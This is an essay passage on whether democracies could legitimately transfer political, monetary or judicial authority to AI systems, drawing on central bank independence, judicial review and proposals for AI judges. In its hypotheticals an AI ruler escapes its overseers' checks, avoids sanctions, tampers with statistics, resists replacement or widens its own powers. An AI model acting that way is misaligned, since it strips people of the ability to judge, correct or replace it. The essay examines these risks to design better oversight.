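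A country could try to prevent this by giving all copies of a model a single vote. But digital minds might then no longer outnumber human voters, so AI could not come to rule this way. The country could ban anyone from editing a mind that has the vote, but then nobody could repair one that went wrong. A limit on how many new minds people may create each year seems more promising. The existing voters, all human at first, would then decide how quickly to give up their majority, which is close to an ordinary vote to transfer authority.

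Another reader doubted that humans would notice much difference between a single AI despot and a 99% digital electorate. Someone replied that one person's vote has almost no influence in any large democracy. But humans making up 1% of the electorate usually could not vote out a government even if they all voted the same way.

### Political questions without a correct answer

Adelstein's case works only if some decisions are better than others, because otherwise an AI could not be better at finding them. The philosopher Daniel Innerarity (2023), in *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take-over of democracy*, argues that politics deals with questions where it is still unclear what to do after people have collected the data and heard the experts. Suppose a town can afford either a clinic or a school. An AI could forecast whom each would help, but no forecast can settle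 whether the town should care more about its patients or its pupils. Innerarity concludes that, however far the technology advances, AI could take over politics only by making bad decisions about the central political questions.

His description of AI as following if-then rules and struggling with context and ambiguity is out of date, since people now routinely ask language models ambiguous questions and get sensible answers. He also argues that an AI cannot be better than voters at finding the correct answer to a question that has none, and this argument does not depend on the technology.

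Adelstein replies that if there are no moral truths, AIs should seek a compromise between the views people would hold after careful reflection. Suppose half of people would want to maximize total welfare, 30% would see no moral reason to create extra happy people, and 20% would count an extra life as good only above a certain level of happiness. The AIs would decide as if each view held that share of the seats in a parliament.

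But the proportions do not determine the compromise, and choosing a rule for reaching it is a political decision too. If the largest group wins every vote, the people who want to maximize total welfare always get their way, whereas if each group controls a share of the resources, the smallest gets a fifth. The AI would also need to know what people value. One Forethought reader complained that others keep giving the wrong reasons for the reader's vote for Brexit, and doubted that even a superintelligent AI could infer the true ones from the vote. The AI could ask people, as Landru does, but many have never thought about whether to create extra happy lives.

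Innerarity thinks that democracies usually make better decisions than their rivals, but that their legitimacy ultimately comes from popular authorization. The outcome view denies this, so his argument will not persuade Adelstein. The argument also does not clearly rule out a transfer, since the people might authorize an AI to settle the questions that evidence leaves open. It limits the outcome view without refuting it, because many political questions do have wrong answers, such as policies that cause famine.

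### Who could judge the results

Rost considers the outcome view the strongest case for AI governance, but he asks how anyone could tell that the decisions were good. If an AI may rule only because it governs well, somebody independent has to check its record. Rost warns that eventually only the AI might be able to tell whether the measures of good government still capture what people care about, in which case the check would no longer be independent.

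Suppose voters judge Landru's health policy by life expectancy. Ten years later, Landru reports that life expectancy has become misleading and proposes a new index, on which its policy scores very well. Voters who cannot assess the index must either trust Landru or insist on a measure that may be out of date.

A defender can correctly reply that a ruler can be good even if nobody can prove it, but this doesn't help voters decide whether to install one. A better reply is that people can judge some results without sophisticated measures, since they would notice a famine or a war. But results are hardest to judge for the decisions that Adelstein thinks matter most. If an AI filled a galaxy with barely happy minds instead of a smaller number of very happy ones, nobody could tell from the result whether it had chosen correctly.

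His test for philosophical aptitude has a similar weakness. A critique written by an AI and posted by a reader of Forethought's newsletter lists as a fatal flaw that philosophers cannot write a test for the right answers because they disagree about what those are. In the podcast with Forethought, Adelstein discussed training AIs to reason in different ways and seeing whether they reach the same conclusions. Agreement would be some evidence that the conclusions are right, but AIs that learned from much the same text might make the same mistakes.

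The timing makes this worse, because Adelstein would hand over most decisions only once AIs are immensely more capable than people, which is when Rost expects independent evaluation to break down. Voters would have to rely on the AI's record from when it was less capable and had less power. The outcome view is therefore easier to defend for narrower jobs whose results outsiders can check, such as keeping inflation close to a target.

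## What delegation to central banks shows

In most rich countries, unelected central bankers are responsible for keeping inflation close to a target, and few people conclude that those countries have stopped governing themselves. This makes central banks the obvious precedent for a vote to give decision authority to an AI. How strongly the precedent supports such a vote depends on why people accept delegation to central banks.

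Central banks make decisions with large effects, so the reason for delegating to them cannot be that the decisions are small. The philosopher Jens van 't Klooster, in *The Ethics of Delegating Monetary Policy* (2020), cites an estimate that when the US Federal Reserve raises its target interest rate by one percentage point, industrial production falls by 4.3% over two years. After the Brexit vote in 2016, the Bank of England expected inflation to exceed its target but chose not to raise rates, arguing that a rise would have put 250,000 people out of work.

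In *Unelected Power*, the former central banker Paul Tucker (2018) describes an independent agency as one that controls its own policy tools, has policymakers with secure jobs, and has a budget that politicians do not set every year. Central bankers usually serve long fixed terms, and a government can dismiss them only for serious misconduct. A finance minister who dislikes a rate rise can complain but normally cannot reverse it.

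### Why elected governments gave up interest rates

Suppose a government promises 2% inflation, and workers believe it and accept 2% pay rises. Before an election, the government could cut interest rates and let inflation reach 5%. Wages would lag behind prices, so employers would hire more people and unemployment would fall for a while. But the next year, workers would expect 5% inflation and ask for 5% more pay. If inflation then stayed at 2%, wages would rise faster than prices and employers would lay people off, so the government would be tempted to allow 5% again. The country would end up with higher inflation and no extra jobs.

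Economists call this problem time inconsistency. The government may sincerely want low inflation, but people doubt its promise because they know it will later have a reason to break it. Officials who never face an election, and whose legal duty is to keep prices stable, can make the promise more believable. Monnet, in *The Democratic Challenge of Central Bank Credit Policies*, adds that politicians in office could distort elections if they controlled money creation, for example by making credit cheap for voters whose support they need. On this argument, taking that control away from them protects democracy.

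British politicians were slow to accept this. *The Bank of England's statutory monetary policy objectives* (Salib and Ghazaleh, 2025) recounts that Margaret Thatcher rejected her chancellor's proposal for an independent bank in 1988, saying that people would see it as "an abdication by the Chancellor". In the months before the 1997 election, a later Conservative chancellor repeatedly refused the Bank's advice to raise interest rates. Labour won, and within days Gordon Brown, the new chancellor, announced that the Bank would set rates itself.

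Labour had not campaigned on this. Its manifesto promised to free monetary policy from "short-term political manipulation" but did not mention independence. Brown's adviser Ed Balls later recalled that the party feared its opponents would say a vote for Labour was a vote for higher interest rates. Parliament passed the necessary law in 1998, so the grant had democratic authorization, but most voters had not known they were choosing it. Anyone who thinks authorization must be informed should find this troubling, although at any election since, voters could have elected a party that promised to reverse the grant.

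### Two accounts of when delegation is permissible

In 1964, the economist Paul Samuelson told the US Congress that an independent central bank had no place in American life, because elected governments should be able to reverse the decisions of unelected experts. Van 't Klooster replies that this principle would also rule out competition authorities and leave generals unable to make decisions in a war. His main objection is that the principle would restrict democracy. Whether to have an independent central bank is a contested political question, and the principle would stop voters and their representatives from choosing to have one.

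Van 't Klooster requires more than a vote, although his position resembles the permissive view. He assumes that elected governments should normally have the final say over economic policy, so a government that gives up some control must show that doing so serves its own aims. It has to weigh the policies it can no longer pursue against the improvement it expects in monetary policy. A left-wing government might accept an independent bank because stable prices help it to borrow cheaply for schools. A government that delegated because it secretly wanted to protect the financial industry from inflation would not have justified its decision.

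The historical record does not show clearly how much improvement to expect. Van 't Klooster mentions that Thatcher's monetary policy, which the Bank of England opposed, wiped out 15% of British industry. But he also mentions that Germany's central bank contributed to hyperinflation between the wars. He leaves it to elected governments to weigh such evidence and defend their choice to voters.

Tucker is stricter. He denies that expertise is enough to justify independence, since experts could give public advice to a politician who then decides. Nor is a commitment problem enough. In The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, he points out that such problems run through every part of government, so this test alone would justify delegating nearly everything. His full list of conditions, reprinted in Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate*,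 is roughly as follows:

1. The legislature can specify the goal.
2. Society's preferences about it are fairly stable, and the problem is a costly one.
3. Politicians cannot credibly commit to the policy themselves.
4. The tools should work, and experts outside the agency can judge them.
5. The agency will not have to make big choices about distribution or values, or shift political power.
6. The legislature is able to oversee both the agency and the arrangement as a whole.
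7. Society can give officials enough esteem for doing the job well to keep them to the goal.

He also wants wide public debate before authority is delegated. Labour was silent on central bank independence during the 1997 campaign, which did not help such debate, though politicians had been discussing the idea since the 1980s.

The point about expertise matters most for AI, because many arguments for giving AI systems authority start from the claim that they will make better decisions than people.

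### How much a mandate leaves open

The usual defence of central banks is that politicians choose the goal and officials only work out how to reach it. In *Central Banks*, Van 't Klooster (2025) argues that this is true of only part of the job. Officials must first turn a vague phrase such as "price stability" into a number. They then choose a strategy and the tools to pursue it, set the interest rate, and decide which assets to trade. The defence fits decisions about interest rates best, but even there the evidence seldom points to a single correct rate.

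The European Central Bank decided for itself what price stability means. In 1998 it chose inflation below 2%, in 2003 it changed the target to below but close to 2%, and in 2021 it settled on 2%. The treaty that governs the bank did not change. Monnet compares a central bank's mandate to an incomplete contract, because no legislature can foresee every situation in which the bank will have to act.

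This mattered less while central banks mainly adjusted short-term interest rates. After the financial crisis of 2008, they began to buy bonds on a large scale to lower long-term rates as well. By the end of 2018, the ECB had spent €2.6 trillion. Its corporate purchases included bonds of the luxury firm LVMH, the airline Ryanair and a gambling company, and van 't Klooster reports that they included nothing from sustainable energy. One study of the Bank of England's purchases estimated that they made the poorest tenth of British households about £3,000 richer and the wealthiest tenth about £350,000 richer. Wealthy households gained more partly because they already owned more, but a finance minister who proposed a tax cut with these results would have had to defend it in Parliament.

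The people making these choices are also an unusual group. In data on 20 central banks from 1950 to 2000, 95% of board members were men, and 47% had never worked outside finance or bureaucracy. Those from finance preferred higher interest rates than those from government. Such a narrow group might be acceptable if it only had to keep prices stable, but it is less suited to deciding who should gain from bond purchases.

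Van 't Klooster concludes that the arguments of the 1990s no longer justify central bank independence in its present form. He would keep it, but he thinks governments should rewrite central banks' mandates or have more say over the tools they use. Central banks seem to pay attention to politics even without formal orders. A few days after Joe Biden won the presidency, for example, the Federal Reserve announced that it would join an international network on green finance. But van 't Klooster doubts that following the political mood can replace formal authorization.

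This history is evidence for the view that authorization must be renewed. A legislature can grant a power for good reasons and leave the wording unchanged for twenty years, and the job can still grow beyond what those reasons justify.

### How hard each grant is to change

Central banks differ a good deal in how easily elected politicians can change their goals or overrule them.

| Central bank | Who sets the inflation target | Who can override its decisions | What it takes to change its legal goals |
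|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | The Treasury | The Treasury, in an economic emergency | An act of Parliament |
| Reserve Bank of New Zealand | The finance minister | The Governor-General, through a reserve power | An act of Parliament |
| US Federal Reserve | The bank itself | Nobody | An act of Congress |
| European Central Bank | The bank itself | Nobody | A change to the EU treaties |

Under the UK's *Bank of England Act 1998*, the Treasury can, after consulting the governor, give the Bank orders on monetary policy if it believes that the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require them. An order lapses after 28 days, not counting long parliamentary breaks, unless both Houses of Parliament approve it, and it cannot last longer than three months. While in force, it suspends the Bank's duty to keep prices stable.

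The threshold for using this power is high. When members of Parliament asked for examples in 1997, a Treasury minister said that the 1992 currency crisis, which forced Britain out of Europe's exchange-rate system, would probably not have qualified, but that something like the Gulf War might. Salib and Ghazaleh write that no government had used the power by January 2025. The Bank's governor told a parliamentary committee in 2021 that using it during the pandemic would have been "a catastrophic mistake". The Treasury can also guide the Bank more gently through a letter, sent at least once a year, that sets the inflation target and describes the economic policy the Bank should support.

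A legislature can change a central bank's goals quickly, as New Zealand's did in 2023. A 2019 amendment had required the Reserve Bank to support employment as well as stable prices (New Zealand Treasury, 2023). Two parties campaigned in the 2023 election on removing the employment goal, and won. Their bill was the new government's first, and Parliament passed it under urgency in two days that December (RNZ, 2023). The inflation target remained at 1% to 3% (Reserve Bank of New Zealand, *Monetary Policy Remit amended*, 2023) and officials still set interest rates, so voters had changed the bank's goals without taking over its decisions.

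Voters in a eurozone country cannot change the ECB's goals on their own, because that requires a treaty change that every member state must agree to. This makes the promise of stable prices more believable, since no single government can withdraw it before an election. But if most Germans or most Italians came to think the goal was wrong, they could do little about it unless they persuaded every other country or left the EU. The grant is still a delegation, because the member states together can take it back, but for any one of them it is closer to alienation than the British version is.

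### Germany's limited exception

German law treats independent agencies as a problem for democracy. Tucker notes that the constitution formally allows none except the central bank, though practice may be looser. The question reached court when citizens challenged the Maastricht Treaty, which set up the plan for the euro. In October 1993, the Federal Constitutional Court (1993) found only one of the complaints admissible, then rejected it.

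The court accepted that the treaty would put monetary policy almost beyond the reach of parliament and voters, and that this limited the principle of democracy. It allowed the limit for two main reasons. Parliament had amended the constitution in 1992 to permit a transfer to an independent European bank committed to stable prices. Experience had also shown that an independent bank protects a currency better than politicians who need short-term support. But the court said this reasoning did not extend to other areas of policy.

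The Federal Constitutional Court also denied that Germany was submitting to an "automatism", a self-running process towards monetary union that nobody could steer. Each further step depended either on conditions that parliament could foresee or on the government's consent, which parliament could influence. A law that let an AI system take on new subjects whenever it performed well would probably fail this test.

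The court enforced the limits of the exception in May 2020, when it ruled on the ECB's purchases of government bonds. The EU's court had approved the programme. The German judges found no breach of the ban on financing governments, partly because the bank had limited its purchases and states could not know which of their bonds it would buy. But they held that the ECB had exceeded its powers, because it had not shown that it had weighed the programme's effects on savers, house prices and the wider economy. If it did not show this within three months, Germany's central bank would have to stop taking part.

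The ECB supplied documents, the German parliament declared itself satisfied, and in 2021 the court refused to take the matter further. Many lawyers objected to a national court overruling the EU's court, and it is debatable how much the ruling changed. Still, the ruling shows one way to supervise experts. The judges required the bank to give reasons that outsiders could examine, but did not tell it what to buy.

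### An AI with the same mandate

Suppose the British Parliament replaced the Bank of England's rate-setting committee with an AI system and left the rest of the 1998 act unchanged. The committee has nine members. When the act was new, the Bank explained that the chancellor would appoint four of them from outside the Bank, and that a Treasury observer could attend and speak but not vote.

Anyone could still check whether inflation met the 2% target, because the national statistics office calculates it independently of the Bank. Judging the AI's skill would be harder, because rate changes take a year or two to affect prices, and a war or a pandemic can push inflation off target whatever the rate-setter does. Even a five-year trial would provide only a few tests. Parliament could have the AI publish the rate it would have chosen alongside the committee's for several years. That would test its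 forecasts, but nobody would know how its rates would have affected the economy.

A narrow scope would be easier to write into law than to maintain. Parliament could let the AI set one interest rate and forbid it to buy anything. But the committees of 2008 also started with narrow jobs, and in a crisis there would be pressure to let a successful AI do more. Tucker thinks an agency should consult elected politicians before using its legal powers in ways nobody had contemplated. The law could require an AI to return the decision to people whenever rates approached zero or markets stopped working. Someone other than the AI should decide when that had happened.

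The AI could publish reasons for its decisions, probably more of them than any committee. But, as Lazar's distinction between justifying and explaining suggests, persuasive minutes would not prove that the AI had chosen the rate for the reasons it gave. Committee members also vote separately, which Tucker values because it reveals disagreement and discourages members from substituting their own goals for the legislature's. Nine copies of one model would mostly agree and would probably make the same mistakes. Models from several companies might disagree more usefully.

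A government could switch to another rate-setting model more easily than it could dismiss a central bank governor, so Rost's claim that replacing personnel has no equivalent when the agent isn't a person seems too strong. But that ease is a problem, because a central banker's job security stops ministers from punishing an unpopular rate rise. A minister who could retrain the model a month before an election would in effect be setting interest rates again. To prevent this, Parliament could license a model for a fixed term, forbid changes during that term except to fix dangerous faults, and require both ministers and an independent body to approve its successor.

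It is also unclear what would keep the AI to its goal. Tucker expects central bankers to keep prices stable partly because they care about their reputations. An AI may not care about its reputation. The company that made it would, but mainly to sell its product, and some of its customers would be banks that profit from knowing where interest rates are going.

Finally, overseers have to be able to judge the results. Legislators can judge human central bankers because they have economists on staff, and universities and banks employ many more people who understand the subject. The same people could judge an AI that was somewhat better at the job. If its advantage came from methods none of them could follow, they could still see whether inflation was near 2%, but they could not tell whether a recession had been necessary to keep it there.

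### Three checks that could fail together

Rost thinks this last difficulty would spread to everything else. He divides accountability into transparency, answerability and sanctions. An institution is transparent if outsiders can see what it does and why, and answerable if it has to justify its decisions to someone. Sanctions are the consequences it faces for doing badly.

In a central bank, he argues, one of these can be weak while the others remain strong. A bank might explain its decisions poorly, but its governor still has to testify before legislators who know something about monetary policy, and the government can appoint someone else when the governor's term ends. With an AI far more capable than its overseers, all three would weaken for the same reason. Legislators could not follow its reasoning, so they would learn little from its testimony. They would not know whether it deserved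 a sanction, and it might be able to avoid one anyway.

Suppose, for illustration, that a country has three checks and each misses a seriously bad decision one time in five. If the checks fail independently, all three miss it only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they always fail together, all three miss it 20% of the time, so they protect the country no better than one check would.

Rost's claim is conceptual, and he did not measure how often checks fail in any institution. It is also partly true by definition, because he calls a gap in ability "radical" when it is wide enough to weaken the mechanisms that hold central banks to account. Readers cannot tell from his argument how wide that is, but researchers could start to find out by planting errors in the decisions of AI systems of different abilities and recording which checks catch them.

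The checks on central banks are also less independent than Rost suggests. In 2021, a House of Lords committee examined the Bank of England's bond purchases and concluded that the Bank published too little detail for Parliament and the public to hold it to account. Poor transparency had weakened accountability even though both the Bank's officials and those overseeing them were human. The change Rost describes may therefore be one of degree.

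Rost's argument is also weaker for jobs with a simple measure of success. Shoppers notice when prices rise by 10%, and they can demand a different rate-setter without understanding the current one's decisions. This check would still work if an AI were far more capable than the people judging it, as long as it could neither tamper with the statistics nor prevent its own replacement. Rost himself suggests limiting AI authority to areas where people can judge it by its results.

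### Which transfers the precedent supports

Setting interest rates is the best-supported case for delegating to an AI, since the task meets most of Tucker's conditions whoever does it. But delegating to a human committee has already solved the commitment problem. Parliament would therefore have to justify replacing the committee on the grounds that an AI would make better decisions, and it could get much of that benefit by having the AI advise the committee. On van 't Klooster's account, a government could still choose the AI if it could explain why this served its economic aims better. That decision would belong to Parliament, not to a committee that had gradually come to adopt whatever the model recommended.

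The central bank precedent gives more support to an AI that sets interest rates than to one that sets benefit levels, even though interest rates affect more people. An AI that applies a benefit formula fixed by the legislature is doing ordinary administration and needs no independence from ministers. But one that chooses the formula decides who gets how much, and Tucker gives tax and social security as examples of what a legislature should not hand to an independent agency.

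Bank supervision is less suited to delegation than setting interest rates, though the two look similar. Tucker criticizes the existing arrangement as a "trust us" regime because supervisors say they cannot publish what they know about a bank's health. As a result, nobody can check their work until a bank fails. Putting an AI in charge would not remove the secrecy. Criminal sentencing involves basic rights, so courts are a better guide to it than central banks are.

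The precedent of central banks does not support letting an AI make all legislation. No legislature could specify a single goal for every law, and most laws involve choices about distribution or values. The legislature meant to oversee the AI would also have given up its main job. Many democrats accept central banks partly because elected politicians still decide nearly everything else, including what the banks are for.

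## What delegation to courts shows

Courts settle many questions that supporters of democracy would not give to central banks, such as who goes to prison and what rights a minority has. If a people can legitimately leave those questions to unelected judges, it may seem free to leave them to an AI too. But courts are a harder precedent to use than central banks, because people disagree about what a good ruling looks like and about whether some courts should have their powers at all.

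No statistic shows whether a court was right, whereas anyone can check whether a central bank has hit a 2% inflation target. In 2003, the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that the state could not limit marriage to a man and a woman. The two sides disagreed about what equality requires, and better data would not have settled that disagreement.

Some courts can also overrule the legislature. Parliament can change the statute under which a judge sentences a burglar, but if a judge strikes down a statute, that decision may be final unless the country amends its constitution. In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2006) reports that American courts struck down 170 labour laws between 1880 and 1935.

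### Freeman and Waldron on judicial review

Judicial review lets courts set aside statutes that violate constitutional rights. Critics call it undemocratic because they think of democracy as a form of government, with equal votes and majority rule. Freeman (1990), in *Constitutional democracy and the legitimacy of judicial review*, argues that democracy is more basically a form of sovereignty, in which free and equal citizens together hold the original authority to decide how to govern themselves. Their equal status includes basic rights besides the vote. When they choose a constitution, they could agree to let judges protect those rights against later legislatures, which Freeman calls a "shared precommitment" to remain equals.

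Waldron thinks that judicial review disenfranchises citizens. He imagines a citizen who loses a dispute about rights and asks of the people who decided it, "Why them? Why not me?" If a legislature decided, a fairly good answer is that she had the same vote as everyone else in choosing its members, and that they settled the matter by majority vote, which gives each opinion equal weight. If nine judges decided, the best answer is that elected politicians appointed them. Judges also decide by majority vote, but they represent nobody, so Waldron sees no reason of fairness to count their votes equally.

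Waldron objects to courts having this power only in countries with working elections and decent courts, where most people care about rights but disagree in good faith about what they are. He thinks legislatures there protect rights at least as well as judges do. His examples include the British Parliament's debates in the 1960s on abortion, homosexuality and the death penalty. Judges, by contrast, spend much of their effort on precedents and the wording of old texts.

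He had replied to Freeman in *Freeman's Defense of Judicial Review* (1994). In the later article, he objects to the general idea that judges merely enforce a people's earlier commitment. A country may have committed itself to free speech without deciding whether that includes unlimited spending on elections. If citizens disagree about this, a court that settles the question is making a new decision.

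This is a strong objection to Freeman when the content of a right is unclear. It is weaker when a majority takes the vote away from a religious minority, because hardly anyone could do that out of honest disagreement about what equal citizenship means. Waldron's conditions would also be unmet in that case, since he assumes a majority that cares about other people's rights. So both philosophers could accept a court blocking such a law.

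### What follows for an AI court

If Waldron is right, the human constitutional courts that democracies already have can't justify an AI one, because they are not legitimate enough to serve as a model. An AI might avoid one of his complaints, since it could reason directly about the moral question instead of getting lost in precedents. But the citizen who asked why judges should decide would have at least as much reason to ask that about an AI.

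A supporter could answer that the voters chose the AI. Waldron addressed a similar answer in *A Right-Based Critique of Constitutional Rights* (1993). He allowed that democratic principles might be a reason to let a people try dictatorship if they wanted to, but this would not make the dictatorship democratic. By the same reasoning, it might be wrong to stop a country from installing Landru, even though Landru would lack an elected parliament's claim to obedience.

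If Freeman is right, the precedent supports giving an AI authority only to protect equal citizenship. Freeman's argument might justify letting an AI court strike down the law against the religious minority, but not letting it set taxes or rewrite the criminal code. The argument also counts against Landru, because citizens who limit their legislature to remain sovereign equals cannot give the same reason for handing their sovereignty to someone else.

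Even in this narrow role, an AI court could face a conflict of interest. Suppose voters approve a law that widens the court's powers, and a citizen claims that the law violates equal citizenship. The AI would have to rule on whether its own powers can be expanded. Human constitutional courts sometimes face similar conflicts, but their judges eventually retire, so none of them holds the added powers indefinitely.

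### How voters can answer a court

A country can override a court's constitutional ruling by amending the constitution. In the United States, this requires two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, so thirteen states can block an amendment, and the thirteen smallest have less than 5% of the population. Amendments can still pass quickly. In December 1970, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not lower the voting age for state elections, and an amendment lowered it the next July. But after the court struck down the federal income tax in 1895, it took 18 years to restore the tax by amendment. Waldron objects that such requirements favour whatever the judges happened to decide.

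Voters can also elect politicians who will appoint different judges. This usually takes years, because a seat has to fall vacant. Waldron adds that the more we value judges for their political backing, the less reason there is to prefer them to politicians.

Canada has a more direct method. Under section 33 of its Charter of Rights and Freedoms, the "notwithstanding clause", a legislature can declare that a law will operate despite certain Charter rights. The declaration expires after five years unless the legislature passes it again. Canadian legislatures must face an election at least every five years, so voters normally have a chance to replace the politicians who used the clause before the declaration expires.

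Quebec's law on shop signs shows how a legislature can temporarily override a court ruling. In 1988, Canada's Supreme Court struck down the province's requirement that commercial signs be only in French. According to JCCF (2026), a Canadian legal advocacy group, Quebec responded with a new law and a five-year override. When the override expired in 1993, Quebec did not renew it and let shops use other languages as long as French was more prominent.

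Waldron counted Canada among the countries with strong judicial review despite its notwithstanding clause, because legislatures rarely used it. Blakes' *Judicial review notwithstanding the Charter notwithstanding clause*, however, describes provinces increasingly using the clause or threatening to. Waldron also thought the clause forces legislatures to misrepresent their views. A legislature may care about free speech and disagree with the court about what free speech requires, but using the clause makes it appear to reject free speech.

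In November 2026, the Supreme Court largely upheld a Quebec law that bans many public employees from wearing religious symbols at work. CBA National's *Supreme Court upholds Quebec's secularism law* (2026) reports that the judges accepted Quebec's use of the notwithstanding clause before any court had ruled against the law. But courts can still declare that a law protected by the clause is inconsistent with Charter rights, according to Calgary Dispatch's *Supreme Court largely upholds Quebec's Bill 21* (2026). Lawyers interviewed in Mach's *SCC's Bill 21 ruling offers new tool to challenge notwithstanding clause uses* (2026) expect this to encourage more challenges. In March 2027, the Supreme Court is due to hear a Saskatchewan case about such declarations.

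The clause cannot override the right to vote and to stand for election, so the court unanimously refused to let Quebec apply the law to members of the legislature (Hartery, 2026, *Supreme Confusion, Notwithstanding*). A province that handed all lawmaking to an AI would probably face the same limit, since the right to elect a legislature means little if the legislature decides nothing. The limit also fits Freeman's view, because it specially protects the rights that make citizens political equals.

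A country could attach a similar clause to an AI court, so that an ordinary majority could set aside any of its rulings for five years. It could go further and copy the United Kingdom, where judges can declare that a statute violates human rights but the statute stays in force. Waldron's main objection would then not apply, since he directs it only at courts that can refuse to apply a law. But he admits that what courts announce about rights can still constrain legislatures somewhat. Politicians would find an AI with an excellent reputation even harder to ignore than a court of human judges.

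### Volokh's test for AI judges

Most judges spend their time on questions such as whether a tenant broke a lease, and an AI could take over that work without having the power to strike down laws. In *Chief Justice Robots*, the law professor Eugene Volokh (2019) argues that we should accept an AI judge once its opinions persuade experts as often as human judges' opinions do.

In Volokh's test, an AI and perhaps ten average judges write opinions in the same ten cases. A panel of perhaps ten retired judges reads the opinions without knowing which the AI wrote. The AI passes if it does at least as well as the average judge. For a seat on the Supreme Court, it would have to match respected appeal judges. Volokh does not care whether the AI reasons as a lawyer would or feels compassion, as long as its opinions are good. He would first have it draft opinions for human judges, then let it decide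 cases itself once they regularly adopted its drafts.

He uses persuasion as the test because lawyers often disagree about which decision is correct, but an evaluator can always say whether an opinion convinced her. For fact-finding, he would instead use recorded testimony from cases where the organizers know who lied.

The test has a weakness that gets worse as the AI gets better at writing. Volokh's AI would write the best opinion it could for each side and then issue the more persuasive one. Suppose its opinion for a tenant would convince 90% of evaluators and its opinion for the landlord 88%. The tenant would keep the flat, but the percentages would mostly reflect the AI's skill at arguing either side. More persuasive arguments can also be less accurate, as they were in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments on the public. Volokh expects retired judges to be harder to fool because they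 have spent decades listening to lawyers.

A better test would show the evaluators the opinions for both sides together. It would also include cases where the law is settled, and repeat some cases with only the defendant's name changed to see whether the result changes.

In *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions*, Re (2024) predicts that once persuasive writing is easy to produce, there will be a kind of arms race in which judges use AI to make their decisions sound more legitimate and the public becomes more cynical to avoid being fooled. An opinion that convinced a panel of retired judges might then do little to convince the person who lost the case.

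Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, objects to judging an AI only by its output. He argues that even if an AI accurately predicted what a good judge would decide, its prediction would come from correlations with things like patterns of syntax in legal texts. Volokh can reply that a litigant needs a sound decision, however it is reached. That seems right for cases like those in the test. But a system that relied on the wrong patterns could fail without warning in a new kind of case.

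Under Volokh's plan, an AI's right to judge would come from the people who appoint it, not from passing the test. He expects companies to offer AI judges with rival legal philosophies, and he would let elected politicians, or experts chosen by voters, sit on the panel. The country would replace its AI judges every three years and run the test again. To stop each new government from remaking the courts, panel members could serve staggered 18-year terms. This plan would meet the demand for renewed authorization much better than appointing human judges for life does.

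Volokh would also let an all-human council review the most controversial constitutional decisions, such as those on abortion or guns. So even an enthusiastic defender of AI judges is prepared to withhold from them the questions that would make courts a useful precedent for Landru.

In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Kieffaber (2026) imagines another way to divide the work. In a new republic, human legislators write the laws, and a state system called Judge.AI applies them and can give advisory opinions in advance. Kieffaber argues that textualists, who think judges should follow the words of a statute, have to welcome this arrangement. But the arrangement leaves lawmaking to people only if the words settle most cases. If a statute bans "vehicles" from a park and someone rides in on an electric scooter, Judge.AI has to decide what the law will be.

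### A judge who could be in the dock

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that a judge should be someone who could stand in the place of the person judged. They call this role-reversibility, and their main example is the criminal jury. A juror who convicts a driver of manslaughter may drive home that evening under the same law. The verdict is a form of self-rule because it comes from someone who could be on trial next. Since an AI cannot go to prison, they conclude that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when robots also stand trial as defendants.

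In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) say that role-reversibility is a reason to keep some judgments human even if AI is superior in every utilitarian sense.

If this argument is right, a referendum may not be enough to authorize AI judges. A defendant who is owed a judge in the same position as himself does not lose that claim because his neighbours voted to give it up. But he could perhaps give it up himself, as American defendants can waive their right to a jury. The argument therefore does not rule out AI judges that both sides have chosen.

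Human judges do not always meet the standard of role-reversibility either. A well-paid judge of sixty is very unlikely to face a shoplifting charge, and no judge can become a company. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could answer that the law against shoplifting still applies to the judge, but then role-reversibility requires little more than being subject to the same law. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, argues that role-reversibility is a means to other ends, which AI judges might achieve without it. If the aim is to prevent cruelty, for example, a legislature could cap the sentences an AI may impose.

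This reply works if role-reversibility matters because of how it makes judges behave, but not if defendants are owed judgment by an equal whatever the result. Role-reversibility also applies to lawmakers. Locke thought that legislators have a reason to make good laws because they go home and live under them. That reason would not apply to Landru, which would never pay the taxes it set.

### From *Loomis* to current rules

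The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered a much weaker use of software in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis challenged his six-year prison sentence because the judge had seen his risk score from a program called COMPAS, whose maker would not reveal how it calculated the score. The court upheld the sentence. According to Rost, it allowed the score to inform a sentence but not determine it, and required warnings to judges about the tool's secrecy and limitations. Later research found that COMPAS predicted reoffending no better than untrained volunteers who were given very little information.

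It is hard to tell whether judges respect this limit. The judge in the case said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, but nobody can check that, perhaps not even the judge. A court system could find out more by withholding the score in a random sample of cases. If defendants with high scores received much longer sentences when the judge saw the score, that would show that the score has a large influence on sentencing despite the warnings.

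Official policies in 2025 still left decisions to human judges. In July, the High Court of Kerala in India told the state's district courts not to use AI to reach any finding or judgment. The same month, the British Ministry of Justice published a plan to use AI widely in courts and prisons, but to support human judgment rather than replace it. Many judges seem to expect this to last. John Roberts, the US chief justice, predicted in a 2023 report that human judges "will be around for a while" (quoted in Lat, *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*).

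Private arbitration, which Volokh suggested could be a testing ground, has gone further. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued entirely in writing. Both sides must agree to use it, and a human arbitrator reviews its work before issuing the award. The parties' consent makes this arrangement easier to justify than an AI criminal court.

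A Canadian ruling in July 2026 matters more for AI systems outside the courts, although it did not involve AI. The case concerned a federal statute that restricted challenges to decisions about officials' conflicts of interest. Schmitz (2026), in *Privative clause struck down; judicial review for 'legality' is constitutionally guaranteed*, reports that the Supreme Court ruled 9–0 that legislatures cannot stop courts from reviewing whether delegated administrative decisions are legal. The constitution guarantees this review for questions of fact as well as law.

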